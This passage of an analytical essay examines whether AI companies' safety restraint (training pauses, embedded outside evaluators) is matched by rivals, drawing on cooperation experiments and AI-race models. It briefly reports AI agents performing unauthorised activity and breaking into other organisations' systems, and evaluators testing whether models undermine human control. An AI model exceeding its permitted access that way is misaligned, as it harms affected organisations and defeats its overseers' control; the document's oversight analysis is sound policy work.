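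Altman promised to match Anthropic's terms while Anthropic was still negotiating them, whereas followers in cooperation experiments respond to a contribution that the leader can no longer change. CNA reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

### How far OpenAI matched it

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, 65 days after Amodei's essay and about a month after Anthropic had let METR in. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, which are the best documented of the four.

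| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's promise | Four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves employees in advance and must be told before substantive talks with others |
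| Publishing | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish what employees tell it, unless it can establish the facts independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

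The other three have narrower tasks. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

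Researchers told NPR that this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

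Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the earlier pledge, which he takes as a sign of retreat. The accord may have made a retreat easier, because OpenAI could fulfil it without meeting Altman's stronger commitment.

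A dispute in October makes the restrictions on talking to staff more worrying. OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. If the two are right, even employees OpenAI has approved may be afraid to speak openly to assessors.

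OpenAI therefore seems to have responded like a typical follower, giving something but less than the leader. The difference can't be expressed as a percentage. OpenAI brought in more organisations than the three Anthropic had named as evaluators, but none of them seems to have access as broad as METR's at Anthropic. OpenAI described the programme as a first phase, so it may still catch up.

Anthropic's contribution has weaknesses too. Gyges, writing before Anthropic published the terms, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company to hold it to account, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, although it pays Accenture for the work and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI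 and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

### Who matched what

The next table lists the evaluator commitment alongside the pauses and delays, including Anthropic's six-week delay in November, described earlier. "Unclear" means the public evidence is inconclusive, not that nothing happened.

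| Act | What the company gave up | Could others see it? | Who matched it, and how far | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks of some reinforcement learning | Announced 18 August, apparently afterwards | Anthropic paused too, probably independently | Resumed under stricter security |
| OpenAI's largest run | Training time until 28 August | Yes, from 18 August | Unclear | Restarted after new requirements took effect |
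| OpenAI's slowing of Astra | Some development time and an earlier release | Yes, from 7 August | Meta delayed a model, for its own reasons | Judged ready for release on 1 September |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Several weeks in higher-risk training environments | Announced 31 August | OpenAI paused too, probably independently | Reasons for resuming unclear |
| Meta's delay of a Muse model | An earlier release | Zuckerberg mentioned it in mid-September | Unclear | Unclear |
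| Anthropic's evaluators | Some secrecy and control | Promise on 12 September, access on 15 October | OpenAI in part, on 16 November; Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised independent evaluation | Continuing |
| OpenAI's second pause | 11 days of training and internal use of its most advanced models | Yes, but it disclosed the end 22 days late | Unclear | Resumed on 1 October after security fixes |
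| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned October release | Through press reports | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's November delay | Six weeks before training its next model | Yes, announced in November | Unclear | Unclear |

The largest gap in the evidence is about the companies that said little. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, but it is unclear whether they have since given evaluators any access, or whether Google or xAI slowed any training while OpenAI and Anthropic were paused.

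### Were the companies trying to lead?

A company that cares only about itself would also stop training if its agents were breaking into other organisations' systems. Suppose a pause costs $50 million in lost time but lowers the chance of a $1 billion disaster by ten percentage points. That reduction in risk is worth $100 million on average, so the company comes out $50 million ahead even if no rival pauses. Rivals who carry on have not taken advantage of a sacrifice, because the company didn't make one.

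OpenAI had good reason to fear such losses. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November. The state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. Without the pauses, OpenAI might have had to account for more incidents.

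The slowing of Astra comes closer to leading, because OpenAI acted before the model had done any harm. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* quotes Altman as writing, at the time of the August announcement, that "we expect confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress". This is a prediction about the whole field, but he did not ask rivals to pause or make OpenAI's restraint depend on theirs.

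Amodei's offer on evaluators was a clear attempt to lead, since he asked every company to act and committed Anthropic before any had agreed. OpenAI responded within the same season, but the accord, the lawsuit and its own incidents were also pushing it towards outside scrutiny, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic's example contributed. OpenAI published its terms only in mid-November, so it is also too early to tell whether Anthropic will cut back its evaluators' access because OpenAI gave less.

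## How far the experiments apply to rival AI developers

Leaders in the experiments can earn less than their followers and still gain by leading. The same could be true of an AI developer that restrains itself, but a developer that falls behind loses customers, staff and influence, so it needs its rivals to match its restraint more closely than followers need to match leaders in the experiments. Models of the AI race suggest that rivals would match it less closely, but also that a company may lose surprisingly little through moderate restraint, even when its rivals profit from it.

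### The case that rivals will exploit restraint

The pessimistic argument has four steps, and its supporters don't all defend every step.

1. Restraint costs a developer its position as well as money. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI, warns that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier.
2. Rivals won't hold back in return. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. It also reports a fear in the United States that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China.
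3. The danger therefore remains. *Who Can Say No?* adds that the world would be "no safer", and Anthropic argued similarly when it dropped its pledge to pause.
4. The developer eventually gives up its restraint.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence for the last step. In the experiment, 338 people raced in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and advance one step, or unsafe development and advance one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race.

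In the fullest analyses, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were 80% to 90% higher after the rival had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was significant in only one of those analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons, and the data did not support the hypotheses they had registered.

The experiment also differs from a public goods game because unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier theoretical model of an AI race, makes the same assumption. Players still responded to their rival's choices. They were more likely to choose safe development if they had just seen the rival choose it, which suggests that both restraint and recklessness can spread.

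### The case for leading anyway

Amodei calls his alternative a "Race to the Top", in which customers, recruits and the media push other companies to adopt one company's responsible practices. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma more directly. It argues that racing increases several risks, that the rewards may be smaller than they seem, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If so, holding back may be in a developer's own interest.

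The pooled experiments add that leading can pay even if rivals match only part of what the leader gives.

However, an AI company's example may also encourage its rivals to develop AI faster. The laboratory game has no similar side effect, because a leader who gives tokens doesn't tempt the followers to take tokens out of the pot. Amodei says the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices.

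### Adding the cost of falling behind

The original break-even formula counts what the leader gives up and what comes back from the pot. To include the cost of falling behind, suppose the leader also loses d for each unit by which its restraint exceeds the followers'. If the leader restrains itself by x units and each follower by mx, the gap is (1 − m)x. The leader's gain or loss is then

x × [q(N − 1)m − (1 − q) − d(1 − m)]

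where N is the number of developers and q is what each of them gets back from one unit of restraint. The leader breaks even when the bracket is zero, which gives

m = (1 − q + d) / (q(N − 1) + d)

The table uses four developers and a return of 0.4, as in the usual game. It is only an illustration because there are no reliable measurements of q or d for AI companies.

| Extra loss per unit of gap (d) | Break-even matching |
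|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.90 |

The required matching approaches 1 as d grows, so a company that cares mainly about its position would lose by holding back much more than its rivals. If companies responded as strongly as followers did in the pooled experiments, a company would gain from leading as long as d stayed below 0.8. The required matching is higher when there are fewer rivals, because fewer companies can respond. With d at 0.4, it is 0.625 for three rivals and 0.83 for two.

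Mathematically, d plays the same role as the dislike of being behind in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's model. But a company can't ignore the loss of its customers the way some leaders can learn to ignore that dislike.

Restraint can also bring private benefits, such as customers' trust, easier recruitment or lower liability after an accident. If these are worth b per unit, the top of the fraction falls by b. When d is 0.4, a benefit of 0.2 per unit brings break-even matching back down to 0.5. A benefit above 1 per unit would make restraint profitable even if no rival matched it.

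The gap disappears if everyone slows down equally. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, relies on this when he argues that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators unilaterally, which probably reduces its lead only a little, but left limits on the speed of development to agreements between companies. Anthropic went further with its six-week delay in November.

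### What a company loses by slowing down alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Devoting more improves a company's chance of winning the prize but raises the shared risk.

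Gan chooses the settings so that racing companies spend 50% of their computing power on this research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. He takes the 75% figure, as an illustration, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then makes one company slow down and works out how its rivals would respond if they cared only about their own payoffs. The last two columns apply his payoff formula to these results.

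| Restrained company's research share | Each rival's research share | Chance of catastrophe | Restrained company's expected payoff (arithmetic) | Each rival's expected payoff (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | – | – |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | −2% | +40% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | −4% | +60% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | −21% | +115% |

In the model, when one company cuts its research share by 40 percentage points, each rival cuts its own by only 4. That is a slope of 0.1, compared with 0.7 in the pooled experiments. Even when the company almost stops its research, the slope is only 0.3. Rivals slow down because the change in their chances of winning alters how much speed is worth to them, not out of fairness. If the prize were smaller, they would respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

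This is a severe form of the leader's curse, since rivals gain far more than the restrained company loses. But the company loses only about 2% by cutting its research share from 50% to 10%. In the laboratory, each token a leader gives lowers the leader's payoff by the same amount, whereas in Gan's model each company starts at the speed that maximizes its expected payoff, so slowing down slightly barely changes that payoff. Deeper cuts lower it more. At a research share of 0.06%, the company's chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%.

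These small losses depend on the assumed risk of catastrophe. The restrained company loses some of its chance at the prize but becomes more likely to survive and enjoy what it has. A company that thought a catastrophe much less likely would expect to lose more by slowing down. The losses could also be smaller than the model suggests, because it leaves out revenue from customers, who would get the computing power that the company no longer spends on research.

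A rule for all three companies would work much better. If they all adopted the 0.06% share, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%, and each company's expected payoff would more than triple. One company acting alone achieves 27% of that reduction in risk.

### When the least careful developer matters most

Gan's model also contradicts the claim that the world is no safer when only one company holds back. When one company almost stops its research, the chance of catastrophe falls by about 18 percentage points. The fall would still be about 14 points if its rivals didn't respond, because the company would no longer be adding its third of the danger.

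That result depends on the assumption that every company adds to the danger. If the danger came only from the least careful company, the same restraint would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, and only because rivals would slow down slightly.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assume that only the winner's precautions matter. In their model, each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level, from 0 to 1, so a careful team that loses does nothing to make the outcome safer.

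Suppose capability ranges from 0 to 1, no team knows its own or anyone else's capability, and each regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. The chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 75% with four. Armstrong and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect", in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others until none gains by going further. This resembles the downward spiral in cooperation experiments, but the teams lower their precautions to win, not because they feel they should match the others.

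An average matching rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose a leader gives 20 tokens and the followers give 20, 20 and 7.4, an average of 79% of the leader's contribution. In the ordinary game, the leader earns 26.96. If the pot instead paid out as though all four had given the smallest amount, the leader would earn 11.84, less than the 20 from keeping the tokens. If each follower gave 15.8, the average would be the same, but the leader would earn 25.28 under that rule.

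Which assumption fits better depends on the danger. A company that stops its own agents from breaking into other computers removes one source of harm, whatever its rivals do. But if it blocks help with biological weapons while a competitor offers it, a would-be attacker can switch to the competitor. One company's restraint is therefore more useful against accidents with its own models than against misuse that any developer could enable.

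### Unequal companies and the people who run them

Laboratory players usually have equal resources, while AI developers differ in how far ahead they are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, in which either can improve its odds of winning by racing while the other pauses. If racing alone multiplies those odds by about 2.7, a frontrunner with an 80% chance of winning when both pause would have a 60% chance if only it paused. A laggard that paused alone would fall from 20% to 8%.

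How much the frontrunner's lower chance of winning matters depends on the value of second place. It reduces the frontrunner's expected payoff by about 2% of the value of winning if second place is worth 90% as much as first, and by about 20% if second place is worth nothing. These figures leave out any change in the risk of disaster. People who see AI as a winner-take-all contest therefore have much more reason to expect a restrained developer to give up than people who expect several companies to prosper.

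Holding back also uses up a larger share of a leader's advantage as a rival catches up. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead but only about an eighth of a year-long one. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also gives 12 months as the longest a leading country could pause before being overtaken, but its model takes a 12-month catch-up time as an input, so it doesn't independently confirm the estimate. Companies in the same country may have less time, since Amodei put Anthropic's lead before it delayed Mythos at several months.

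Companies also make decisions differently from individuals. Fernández Domingos and Han's players and those in the leader games described earlier acted alone, while a company's executives have to deal with boards, investors and staff. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, psychologists have often found that groups cooperate less with each other than individuals do, a pattern they call the discontinuity effect. If this carries over to AI, companies may match a rival's restraint less than the leader games suggest.

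*Who Can Say No?* predicts that investors will resist a slowdown, because the money behind deals such as Anthropic's for computing power "bets on speed". But Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its November delay, so investors don't always punish restraint. Staff may also favour restraint. Investors and staff can therefore make a company more or less willing to match a rival than its executives would be if they decided alone.

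### Whether rivals can see restraint

Followers in the laboratory see exactly what the leader gave. An AI company can claim to have slowed down while training a more capable model in secret, so its rivals may not trust it enough to slow down too.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. Each firm profits from having better technology than its rival, but both risk a disaster if the most advanced technology gets ahead of what people know how to make safe. If the leading firm pauses, its rival catches up, but the leader may gain lasting safety if the rival slows down too.

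If the danger is low enough, both firms race. If it is high enough, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows. At levels in between, either racing or mutual restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. As in Gan's model, the loss is small, but a firm that cares only about profit would still refuse to slow down.

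Secrecy makes mutual restraint harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Suppose people learn to make AI safe half as fast as a racing firm can advance. A firm that is supposed to keep to that slower pace but secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint breaks down if secret racing takes too long to discover. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside companies could shorten this delay.

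Armstrong and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about information. In their examples, if every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% with two teams and from 75% to 80% with four. Unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, which can respond over time, these teams choose their precautions once and can't punish anyone later, so learning that a rival is close mainly gives them a reason to cut corners.

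AI companies can also respond over time, so greater openness seems more likely to help than to harm. But evaluators could report only whether a company is keeping its promise, not how capable its models are. That would make cheating easier to detect without showing rivals how close the race is.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A company can limit exploitation by promising to hold back only while others do. Fudenberg and Koh describe a strict version, in which both firms keep to a safe pace but race forever if either departs from it. When racing is a credible threat, this works if both firms earn at least as much from lasting restraint as from racing. A firm that cheats can then gain only until the other finds out.

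Punishing a rival by racing forever is dangerous if companies can misread one another. Firms in the model learn about their rival late but accurately. A real company could mistake a large safety test for secret training and end a useful agreement.

A conditional promise also sets a weaker example than slowing down does. A company that offers to stop once everyone else has stopped is offering to follow, and if every company makes the same offer, none will stop. Rivals have to see a company slow down to learn whether it can do so without losing its customers or its best researchers.

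A company could instead slow down alone for a limited time and keep doing so only if its rivals respond. If it paused for a month, for example, it would risk only a month of progress. It would need to accept a partial response, because a leader who demanded full matching would soon stop, and one who copied the followers' lower contributions would start the spiral described earlier.

A more practical condition might be for the leader to keep going as long as its rivals match enough of its restraint for it to break even. With d at 0.4, they would need to match at least 62.5%, well below the 79% typical of leader games. But if the leader announced that figure, self-interested rivals might match exactly that much, leaving it with no gain from leading. It would do better to announce a higher figure or keep its minimum private, although rivals would then find its promise harder to rely on.

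A leader can also limit exploitation by starting with a step that sacrifices little. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that one company start by disclosing how it makes decisions about AI, without revealing what its models can do or promising to slow down. This would give rivals little to exploit, but it might not influence them much. In van der Heijden and Moxnes's experiment, followers responded less than half as strongly when setting an example cost the leader nothing.
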